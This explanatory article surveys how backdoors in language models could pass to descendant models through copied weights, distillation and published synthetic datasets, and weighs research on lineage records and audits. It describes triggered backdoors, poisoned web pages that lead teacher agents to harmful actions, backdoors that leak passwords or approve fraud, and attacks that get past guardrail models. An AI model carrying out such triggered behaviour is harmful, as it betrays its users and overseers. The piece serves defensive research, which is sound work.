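# Shared base models, teacher models and synthetic data as routes for common backdoors

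## How models descend from other models, and what a backdoor is

Developers usually build a new language model with the help of an existing one. They copy an existing model's weights and train them further, train a new model on answers generated by an older one, or download a training dataset that somebody else produced with a model. In each case, the earlier model is an ancestor of the new one. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a certain word, phrase or condition. If an ancestor contains a backdoor, its descendants may contain it too, and one trigger could then activate the same hidden behaviour in many models that different companies offer under different names. Whether a descendant inherits the backdoor depends a good deal on which of these practices connects it to the ancestor.

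### From raw text to a finished model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. A large model has billions of weights.

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the text. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, shows it examples of good answers.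 In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, and the developer rewards those that human raters prefer or that a program finds correct, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem.

Here, "base model" means any trained model, fine-tuned or not, whose weights others use as the starting point for their own models. Many writers use the term only for the product of pretraining, but the wider sense is more useful for discussing inheritance.

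The stages differ greatly in cost, which explains most of the copying. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days, including two shorter follow-on stages. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine days. The paper puts the cost at $2.75 million, at two dollars per chip-hour. Olmo is a modest project by comparison with leading systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

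Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the chip-hours for the same family. The 32-billion-weight base took about 1.12 million, including one round of fine-tuning that all variants share. Turning it into a chat assistant took another 7,128, and turning it into a model that reasons at length took 96,561. A developer who downloads the base and makes an assistant from it therefore does less than one per cent of the work. The developer also avoids repeating the experiments and failed runs, which used 82% of all the computing that went into training the family.

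### Three routes of inheritance

Copying weights is the most direct way for a backdoor to pass from one model to another. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious provider who uploads a backdoored model to a public site such as Hugging Face, where users download it and fine-tune it for their own tasks. The provider needs no further access, because the backdoor is already in the weights, though how much of it later training removes is an open question. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a fairly small number of base models supports a wide range of applications, so a weakness in one can reach many users.

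The second route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, without any transfer of weights. The two models may differ in size and come from different developers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fine-tuning smaller open models on reasoning traces from frontier teachers as routine, and as a dominant low-cost way to give them specialised skills. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Developers also use distillation in pretraining, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) cites the Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 as signs that industrial developers may use earlier models, or models from another family, to supervise new ones.

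The third route is a published synthetic training set, a dataset that a model wrote in whole or in part. Producing one can take a lot of computation. Morrison and colleagues report that generating Olmo 3's synthetic data took about 4.9 million chip-hours, on a different and weaker kind of chip than the one used for training. Once the data is public, anyone can download it. Ettinger and colleagues released their fine-tuning data, including synthetic reasoning traces, under the name Dolci. Developers who train on such a set use a teacher model's outputs without having to run the teacher themselves.

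A developer can use a published set of questions and answers as it stands, or keep only the questions and have a teacher model of their choice write new answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studies the second practice and observes that people tend to rely on a few well-known sets, such as Alpaca. Discarding the old answers removes the model that wrote them from the new model's ancestry, or nearly so. The questions still determine what the new teacher is asked, and therefore which of its behaviours appear in the training data.

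A model can descend from other models by several routes at once. For example, Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with a distilled version of Qwen 32B, which has weights derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and was trained on material from DeepSeek-R1.

### How much a student sees of its teacher

Distillation has two main forms, which differ in how much they reveal about the teacher. Given the text "The sky this morning is", a teacher might assign "grey" a probability of 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "clear" 0.1.

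In sampled-text distillation, software draws one word from this distribution, say "grey", and the student trains on that word alone. The student's penalty is −log *q*(grey), where *q* is the probability the student gives the word. Training lowers the penalty by raising *q*(grey), which reduces the total probability of all other words. The example doesn't show that the teacher also gave "blue" a substantial probability. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of training carries no information about the teacher's confidence.

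In logit distillation the student receives the three numbers themselves. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.) Training then shrinks the gap between the teacher's distribution *p* and the student's distribution *q*. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(w) · log [ *p*(w) / *q*(w) ]

The sum runs over every token w. For a student that gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 0.6·log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.25) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.07 with natural logarithms. It reaches zero only when all three probabilities match the teacher's. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls this a richer signal than text for that reason.

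The difference would disappear with enough draws, since a thousand samples from the same sentence would yield roughly 600 greys, 300 blues and 100 clears. In practice, a long stretch of text hardly ever recurs exactly, so the student gets one draw per context. A word with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the teacher will almost never appear in the text, but its probability can be computed from the logits every time. Anything that shifts a teacher's probabilities slightly without changing what it writes is therefore far easier to pass on through logits than through sampled text.

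The richer method requires access to the teacher's logits, which many companies that offer a model only as an online service do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. A developer who wants to imitate such a model has to use its text instead. The standard comparison also requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary of tokens. De Muri and colleagues chose their student models with this in mind, and in their main experiments a smaller Llama model learned from a larger one.

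### What a trigger does, and why ordinary tests miss it

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor in a model that answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that the answer is probably Quito, the model correctly answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the false agreement is the planted behaviour.

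The standard measure of such a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. This rate means little alone, because some models misbehave without any trigger. De Muri and colleagues therefore also report the false trigger rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. A well-made backdoor has a high success rate, a false trigger rate near that of a clean model, and little effect on ordinary performance. When Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, an older model for classifying text, it succeeded on 99.99% of triggered film reviews, while accuracy on untouched reviews fell only from 92.71% to 92.04%, a drop too small to cause alarm.

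Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measured what testers would see with and without a backdoor's trigger. They trained models from three families to refuse ordinary requests that ended with a rare two-letter string, the trigger. They then gave each model the same 120 instructions with the trigger, with six other two-letter strings in its place, and with nothing added, and sampled eight answers each time.

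| Backdoored model | Refusals with the trigger | With a different string | With nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 70.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% |

A tester who used only the unmodified instructions would have seen one to three refusals per thousand answers, from models that refuse almost everything when the trigger is present. More instructions of the same kind would not have helped. The middle column shows that the Qwen model had in effect learned to refuse after almost any stray pair of letters, so a tester who happened to try odd endings would have caught it at once. The Gemma model refused much more selectively. How hard a backdoor is to find depends partly on how exactly it responds to its trigger, which an attack success rate does not measure.

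Finding an exact trigger by blind guessing is impractical. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, and a tester trying a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Real searches can do better than blind guessing, and near-variants of a trigger may work as well as the trigger itself. Some triggers also aren't rare strings. De Muri and colleagues tested backdoored models triggered by a statement of the current year or the mention of a particular company. Ordinary users might well activate these backdoors by accident, but a test suite that didn't include the right year or company would still miss them.

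### A trait is not a backdoor

Much of the research on what models inherit concerns traits, which are behaviours that need no trigger. For example, a model might favour one airline whenever it gives travel advice. A tester can find this trait by asking ordinary travel questions and comparing the answers with those of an unbiased model, though a faint trait takes many questions to detect. If the model favoured the airline only when a certain phrase appeared in the request, that would be a backdoor, and ordinary questions without the phrase would not reveal it.

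Traits and dormant backdoors also reach a student differently. A trait can affect everything the teacher writes, so that each training example pushes the student a little in the same direction. It may even pass through data that has no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. A dormant backdoor, by contrast, may leave the teacher's answers to ordinary questions unchanged. De Muri and colleagues draw this distinction between their work and earlier studies of biased teachers, where the sampled data already contained the bias, openly or in some encoded form. An experiment in which a student picks up its teacher's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a student would pick up a backdoor.

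The boundary between a backdoor and a trait is not perfectly sharp, because a backdoor can also change a model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. In De Muri and colleagues' tests, one backdoored Llama 2 model complied with 93.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 12.7% when it was absent. The clean model complied with roughly 1%. That backdoor is partly a trait, and anyone who sampled training data from the model would soon have noticed something wrong.

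### What makes a backdoor common

A common backdoor is a single backdoor, with one trigger, that many models have because they share an ancestor. If the trigger is a phrase, an attacker could activate the backdoor in all of them by putting that phrase on a web page they all read. To activate unrelated backdoors in a hundred models, the attacker would have to deliver a hundred different triggers.

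The difference is greatest where people use models to check each other. Suppose a company has three models review every payment and blocks any payment that at least one of them flags. If each model wrongly approves one fraudulent payment in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three will approve about one fraudulent payment in a billion. But if all three have a backdoor that makes them approve anything containing a certain phrase, an attacker can get a fraudulent payment approved by including that phrase, and the models' agreement is no evidence that the payment is legitimate.

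Two models descended from one poisoned model can respond to the same trigger word with quite different errors. Zhang and colleagues took the BERT model whose backdoor they had built for judging film reviews and adapted it to an unrelated task, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. In one version, the trigger word sent 99.88% of entries to the category "Animal", compared with about 6% without it, although they had not designed the backdoor to do this. Someone investigating such different failures in two models might not suspect a common origin.

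## Four views of the danger and of lineage records

Researchers disagree about how readily a backdoor in one model would spread to the models descended from it, and about what developers should do in case it does. Most of their views fit one of four positions. The first is that a compromised ancestor endangers everything built on it, and the second is that ordinary backdoors mostly fade or fail to pass on. The third is that developers should track where models and data come from, and the fourth is that they should also audit finished models because origins reveal too little. Researchers don't divide neatly among these positions, and several papers supply the best evidence for one position and then warn against relying on it.

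### A compromised ancestor endangers everything built on it

Security researchers tend to treat a base model as a component in a supply chain. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) study agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. They write that because AI supply chains are highly concentrated, a single compromised base model or data-collection pipeline "could propagate these backdoors across thousands of downstream deployments".

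The attacker doesn't have to know how each developer will fine-tune the model, as long as the backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues call this persistence their key hypothesis, and they test it. They cite another study for the claim that supply chains are concentrated.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) study a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the length of the input. It still worked about 40% of the time after they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task. They similarly conclude that a backdoored base model "can remain a latent threat even after retraining on trusted, private data". This kind of trigger is especially troubling in a shared ancestor because long conversations with ordinary users could activate it in many products, without an attacker having to send anything.

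Boisvert and colleagues extend the argument to teacher models. Developers often have a strong agent (the teacher) browse the web, then train a cheaper agent (the student) on the record of what it did. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the teacher follows them, the student may learn to take the same harmful action whenever it encounters similar text. The attacker needs to control the web page but doesn't need access to the dataset or either model.

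Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed a study of subliminal learning for *Nature*, describes another route, through published datasets, in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Someone could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful fine-tuning data written by it. The data could then pass the goal to "anyone's model who fine-tunes the same base model". Hollinsworth also thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. That is a reason to worry more about inherited traits than about common backdoors, since someone normally has to plant a backdoor with a chosen trigger.

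None of this establishes how many public models contain a backdoor. Boisvert et al. and Wen et al. planted their own backdoors, which shows that such attacks can work under the conditions they tested. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) mentions malicious files that security researchers found on public model-sharing sites, but those files contained code that ran when a user loaded them, rather than a backdoor in the weights.

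Wide distribution also doesn't guarantee wide harm. Boisvert and colleagues note that their attack works only within a fixed set of actions, because an agent's software rejects unsupported commands. If a thousand deployments inherited a backdoor that makes agents send data out through a particular tool, only those with that tool would leak data.

### Ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass

The more reassuring view rests on experiments in which students did not pick up their teachers' backdoors. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored teachers through their logits, using clean questions, and the students misbehaved on fewer than 6% of triggered requests. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found almost no poisoned content in text generated by poisoned models. They say training on synthetic data has "strong resilience" against mainstream attacks.

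Both papers give much the same explanation, that a trigger rare enough to stay hidden is also rare in the questions a developer asks the teacher. If a trigger occurs in one question per million, a set of 52,000 questions, the size of Alpaca, most likely won't contain it. Liang and colleagues add that poisoning the teacher more heavily doesn't help an attacker who can't control those questions. Fewer than one in 400 of the queries they examined touched on a poisoned topic, such as a politician whom the teacher had learned to praise.

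*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A teacher's broad properties can pass to a student trained on its sampled text, but a behaviour that depends on a rare condition is much less likely to pass unless the student learns from logits or the training data exposes the trigger.

Some backdoors that students appear to inherit from a teacher may instead come from the training data. Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same partly poisoned data without a teacher, and several still learned the backdoor. In such cases, replacing the teacher would not remove the danger.

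Subliminal learning seems to have limits too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the study that Hollinsworth reviewed, found that traits passed through unrelated data only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky quotes the lead author, Alex Cloud, as saying that there are therefore "only a limited number of settings where AI developers need to be concerned". How reassuring this is depends on how many developers work in those settings. If most start from the same few base models, teachers and students will often share one.

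These researchers still take the danger seriously. De Muri and colleagues warn that their negative result could create "a false sense of security", and they went on to build a backdoor that did pass to students. Liang and colleagues designed an attack that spreads through synthetic data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* concludes that nobody should treat distillation as a reliable barrier. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that backdoors not designed to survive distillation usually don't. That is less reassuring about a capable attacker, who can expect others to distil a popular model and design a backdoor with that in mind.

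The evidence also concerns teachers and synthetic data, which do not involve copying weights, so it has little bearing on a developer who copies a backdoored base model. A person could consistently believe that poisoned base models are a serious danger and that poisoned teachers are mostly a minor one.

### Developers should track where models and data come from

Cloud and colleagues argue for tracking lineage because inspecting the data failed. They looked for signs of the teacher's trait in its data by reading samples, by asking another model to judge them, and by showing the data to a model without training on it. None of these methods reliably detected the trait, yet students trained on the data acquired it. If a dataset's content doesn't reveal the problem, a developer can still ask which model wrote it and which base that model came from. Since the effect depended on a shared or matched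 base, the developer could then identify which combinations of teacher and student to suspect.

They suggest only that safety evaluations "may" need to examine "the origins of models and training data and the processes used to create them". They worry, among other things, about a company training new models on the output of its earlier ones. If an early version was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend, its data might pass the misalignment on to later versions even after careful filtering.

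*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives a more practical reason. When an audit finds a fault in a base model, an organisation has to work out which of its other models derive from that model, so that it can "revoke, retrain, or fortify" them. Suppose a bank runs forty models and learns that a base model contains a backdoor. Good records would let the bank list the affected models at once instead of investigating all forty.

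Records may be missing or false, so Nikolić and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need them. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect's answers match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match any other model's, the suspect probably descends from that parent. A false match could lead a company to retrain a sound model or begin legal action, and a missed match leaves a faulty model in use. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail if a model has been heavily modified or its developer has deliberately disguised its origin.

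Their test also covers only part of the problem, because they define derivation as fairly light customisation of an existing model, such as fine-tuning. That definition excludes a student model trained on a teacher's text but not built from its weights, though such a student might also have inherited a backdoor.

### Finished models need audits as well

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, argue that checks before training are not enough. They had a model write answers while secretly favouring a person, a country or a religion, and removed every visible reference to the favourite. Student models trained on these answers acquired the preference, including those from other model families. None of the 11 data defences they tried stopped this consistently, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. They recommend adding audits after training and white-box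 methods, which examine a model's weights and internal activations as well as its answers.

The results of Draganov and colleagues suggest that choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family sometimes fails to protect a student. Developers can use lineage records to take this precaution, which would work if traits passed only between models with a common base.

A record can also be complete and accurate without revealing anything wrong. In the poisoned-web-page attack of Boisvert and colleagues, the base model and the teacher are clean, and the developer collected the data itself. *Model-as-a-Trojan* similarly points out that the security tools on model-sharing sites check whether opening a file will run harmful code, but not how the model behaves afterwards. A backdoor in the weights looks like any other capability "until the triggering context appears".

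That last observation is also a problem for auditors, who usually don't know the triggering context. Draganov and colleagues could expose a constant preference by questioning the model directly, but their audits did substantially worse when the preference depended on a trigger. Two of the three defences that Wen and colleagues tested failed to catch their length-based backdoor, and the third gave a signal only in certain configurations. Boisvert and colleagues report that their attacks got past one check of the weights and four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions. So far, there is a stronger case that audits are necessary than that existing ones work.

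### How the positions combine

The view that compromised ancestors are dangerous is compatible with the view that finished models need audits, since the first concerns where a backdoor will end up and the second concerns how somebody might find it. Wen and colleagues hold both that a poisoned base model can endanger its descendants and that defenders need new ways to detect the backdoor. Widespread inheritance makes audits more worthwhile, because finding a backdoor in one popular base model would warn the developers of every model built on it.

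Lineage records and audits are also compatible, and their advocates generally want both. Draganov and colleagues write that robustness "requires combining provenance, distribution-level audits, and post-training model audits", where provenance means the origins of models and data. Cloud and colleagues call for monitoring internal mechanisms as well as origins. Some audits require lineage information. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, so an auditor has to know which model was the teacher. Draganov and colleagues see promise in comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which requires the original base model.

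Lineage records are useful even to someone who thinks that models rarely inherit backdoors. If only certain combinations of base model, teacher and data are dangerous, the records show which models have those combinations.

### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

- How concentrated is the ancestry of the models that people use? The warning about thousands of deployments assumes a few ancestors with many descendants. If developers draw on a wide range of models and datasets, each poisoned one does less damage.
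- Do triggers survive each route of inheritance? The answer may differ for copied weights, logits, sampled text and published datasets, and between backdoors that an attacker designed to spread and those that an attacker did not.
- Does transfer need a common base? Cloud and colleagues found that it did for subliminal learning, while Draganov and colleagues got preferences to pass between unrelated families with a different kind of data.
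- Can anyone establish a model's ancestry when its developer kept poor records or wants to hide it? Tests of descent might fill some of the gaps, but a student trained only on a teacher's text is a harder case than a fine-tuned copy.
- Would knowing the ancestry reveal the trigger? An auditor could have a full list of a model's ancestors and still not know which phrase to try. If comparing related models narrows the search, lineage records can help to discover a backdoor. Otherwise they are useful mainly after somebody has found it by other means.

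## How many models share the same few ancestors

The best evidence of how many models share an ancestor through copied weights comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where developers can record which model they started from. The site grew to more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Researchers have also traced how popular training datasets derive from one another, but they know much less about which teacher models generated them.

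### Family trees of copied weights

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming its parent. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to trace each model back through its parent and earlier ancestors. They also included the tags for adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights), quantised copies (the same weights stored less precisely to save memory) and merges, which combine several models.

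One of their trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Developers made 18 models directly from Granite, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantisation. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants, so the other 128 models in the tree all come from those two. Someone who planted a backdoor in the more popular of the two might reach much of the tree without altering IBM's model.

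Long chains of this kind are uncommon, although a few trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent. Their counts imply that about 21% of these also have a recorded grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent. Most known descendants are therefore one round of fine-tuning away from their earliest recorded ancestor, so a backdoor in that ancestor would have had only that round in which to fade.

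The same data give a rough measure of concentration. The 191,072 models form about 18.3 billion possible pairs, and in 119.8 million of these both models have the same parent. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if the models were divided evenly among 152 parents. That is a small number of parents for a site of this size, but far more than one or two. The count leaves out pairs that share only a grandparent or a more distant ancestor.

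The real trees are larger than the recorded ones because some makers never filled in the tag that names a model's fine-tuning parent. Only about one model in ten has this tag, though the rest also include original models and other kinds of copies. Laufer and colleagues also treat each size of a model as the start of its own tree, so the Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights count as unrelated. This makes sense for copied weights, because a backdoor added to the smaller model after its release would not be in the larger one. But the separate trees would hide a common source if the developer trained both models on the same poisoned data.

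Related models resemble one another. Laufer and colleagues compared the short descriptions that Hugging Face stores for each model, such as its licence, languages and intended task, and found much more overlap within families than between random models. Models with the same parent were more like each other than like their parent, apparently because developers tend to change the same things when they fine-tune. The descriptions don't cover how models behave, but in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark answers of 2,934 models. Knowing which models derived from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7–10 percentage points, so fine-tuned models evidently keep many of their parents' strengths and weaknesses. This is only indirect evidence about whether they would also keep a hidden behaviour, because benchmarks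 test abilities that developers try to preserve, and nobody is trying to preserve the hidden behaviour.

### Which base models developers choose

The popular ancestors change quickly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, which often come from automated software. In those results, they credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of its base model.

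Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share fell when hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and the share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the downloads of recent models.

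Longpre and colleagues also found that more than 22% of recent downloads came from accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently. The largest, LM Studio's community account, accounted for 16.4%. A person who downloads a repackaged Qwen model has to trust both the original developer and the repackager, because a dishonest repackager could add a backdoor that the original model didn't have.

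Qwen has since become the most common base for other developers' models. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes counts from Hugging Face's August 2026 report. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the site, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama. It was gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day.

The table lists these counts alongside downloads in 2026. *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (Business Standard) gives the download figures for Google and Meta, and *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives the figure for Qwen. All three figures come originally from Hugging Face. The derivative counts for Meta and Llama are calculated from the ratios above.

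| Base models | Derivatives, August 2026 | Downloads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 151,448 | 2,045 million |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million |
| Meta, all models | about 58,000 | 227 million |
| Llama only | about 32,000 | – |

Alibaba claims higher figures, at more than 300,000 derivatives and three billion downloads. Part of the gap in derivatives may come from different definitions. In March 2026, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 with Qwen's name among their tags. Many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes those with five downloads or fewer and still finds that fine-tuned models became more concentrated among five sources during 2025, with Qwen ahead of Llama, Mistral,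 Google and DeepSeek.

Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so the 151,448 derivatives don't all share one ancestor. A backdoor in the weights of one Qwen model would reach only the models that developers made from it. The average is about 330 derivatives per Qwen model, but the distribution is surely very uneven, and a few popular sizes probably have many thousands. For all the derivatives to have the same backdoor, it would have to enter before the family branched, for instance through data or a teacher that Alibaba used for every model.

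### Family trees of datasets

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have traced the ancestry of popular fine-tuning datasets twice, in *OpenDataArena* (2025) and *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues started with 83 widely used datasets. Programs built on language models searched each dataset's description page, and any papers, blogs and code repositories linked there, for older datasets that had gone into it. The programs had to distinguish real sources from datasets mentioned only for comparison, and to record the text that supported each link. They repeated the search on every source they found until they reached datasets that had no known sources or dated from before 2020. People checked the links that the programs rated as uncertain.

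Tracing the sources of the 83 datasets produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. *OpenDataArena* had earlier traced 70 datasets to a network of 411, with 941 links. The main ancestors in the two networks match closely, but the same laboratory produced both with nearly the same method, so the later network does not independently confirm the earlier one. Both also depend on documentation, so the programs couldn't find a source that a dataset's makers didn't mention.

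The next table lists the datasets that Li and colleagues found were reused most often. The number in brackets is how many other datasets in the network draw directly on that dataset.

| Field | Most reused datasets |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH (19), GSM8K (14), NuminaMath-CoT (13) |
| Programming | TACO (11), APPS (10), CodeContests (9) |
| General | FLAN (7), Alpaca (6), an unfiltered ShareGPT set (5) |

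Ancestry is most concentrated in mathematics, where MATH contributes directly to 19 datasets in a field of only 99. The network's 285 general datasets are more varied, and even FLAN contributes directly to only seven others.

The two leading mathematics datasets are collections of problems that predate the widespread use of machine-written data. Later developers often kept the problems and had a model write new solutions. Many mathematics datasets therefore share questions but have answers from different sources, which makes the concentration less alarming than it first appears.

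Benchmark questions show how far material can spread through such a network, because anyone can search for their exact wording. Omni-MATH is a test of 4,406 olympiad-level problems that developers are supposed to keep out of training data. Li and colleagues found 3,502 of them in the dataset DeepScaleR and 2,554 in another, Big-Math. The makers of a third dataset, Caco-1.3M, never added Omni-MATH themselves, but they drew on both of these datasets and so included 1,672 of the problems, or 37.95% of the benchmark. Those problems make up only about 0.13% of Caco, if Caco has 1.3 million examples as its name suggests, so its makers could easily have read thousands of examples without noticing.

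The amount of contamination inherited varies a lot. Of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, 564 appear in Open-Platypus. OpenHermes-2.5, which draws on Open-Platypus, has 498 of them, and OmniThought-0528, several steps further removed, has 35. Light-R1 descends from Omni-MATH by two paths but contains fewer than 3% of Omni-MATH's questions. Developers select, filter and rewrite data at each step, so we can't tell how much contamination a dataset has just from knowing that its ancestor was contaminated. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, and reworded questions would add to these totals. Poisoned examples could be passed down the same way, at least where developers copy answers as well as questions.

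Sometimes a dataset inherits the same source twice. Open-instruct-v1 includes both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which itself draws on Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant as a result. If Self-Instruct had contained poisoned examples, training on open-instruct-v1 might have exposed a model to many of them twice.

These networks count datasets, and it is difficult to infer from them how many models were trained on each. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. For most current downloads, outsiders can't look up which datasets the developer used.

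### Who wrote the synthetic datasets

Neither genealogy counts teacher models. When a new dataset reused questions from an older one and had a stronger model answer them, Li and colleagues' programs labelled the link between the two datasets as distillation. But the link leads to the older dataset, and the model that wrote the answers does not appear in the network.

Of the 83 starting datasets, seven have titles that mention a teacher model. Three mention a version of GPT-4, two mention DeepSeek-R1, and two mention QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Seven is the minimum number built with a teacher, because many synthetic datasets have titles that don't mention one. For example, a proprietary model wrote Alpaca's answers, but the dataset's title doesn't show this.

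The omission matters because a shared teacher can connect datasets that have no source in common. Suppose one group writes mathematics problems, another collects questions about law, and both use DeepSeek-R1 to generate the answers. The two datasets would look unrelated in the network, but both would be exposed to a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1. Conversely, five datasets that all take their questions from GSM8K could have five different teachers. To measure how concentrated teachers are, researchers would need to know which version of which model wrote each dataset, how many examples it wrote, and how many models were trained on them.

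### Why a share of models is not a share of use

Many derivatives have almost no users. Of the 1.88 million models available to Longpre and colleagues, about a million had fewer than 200 downloads each and together received 2.4% of all downloads. Another 2,875 models, about 0.15%, received 49.6%.

Download counts are a better guide to how much a model is used than the number of derivatives, but still a poor one. Diario TI explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or an automated process can produce many downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose testing automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. And much of the traffic has little to do with chatbots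 or agents. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date.

Counting a base model's descendants can be a misleading way to estimate how many requests a backdoor in it could affect. Suppose developers have published 100 models, 70 made from base A, 10 from base B and 20 from various others. Together the models answer 100,000 requests a day. Most of A's descendants are experiments, and all 70 together answer 20,000 requests. B's ten descendants answer 60,000 because one of them runs a popular customer-service product. Anyone ranking ancestors by number of descendants would inspect A first, although a backdoor in B could affect three times as many requests.

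Both shares shrink when closed products are counted. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80% of all use. A would then handle 4% of all requests and B 12%. But some companies build closed products on open models without naming them, as the coding company Cursor did with one of its models. If a closed product with a tenth of all use secretly ran on a descendant of A, A's share would be 14% instead of 4%, making it a more important ancestor than B.

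## Whether a backdoor in a base model survives further training

A base model can pass a backdoor to the models derived from it only if the backdoor survives the changes developers make to the weights. Some developers only quantise the model, without training it further, so a backdoor in the original would probably still work in their copies. Fine-tuning usually makes a backdoor less reliable but doesn't remove it completely.

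How dangerous a backdoor remains after fine-tuning depends on what it does. Suppose it makes a coding agent send out a project's passwords, but now works only 20% of the times the agent encounters the trigger. An attacker who gets the trigger into ten unrelated projects still has an 89% chance of stealing at least one set of passwords, if the outcomes are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At a success rate of 2%, the chance is 18%. But an attacker with only one opportunity to get a fraudulent payment approved needs a backdoor that works nearly every time.

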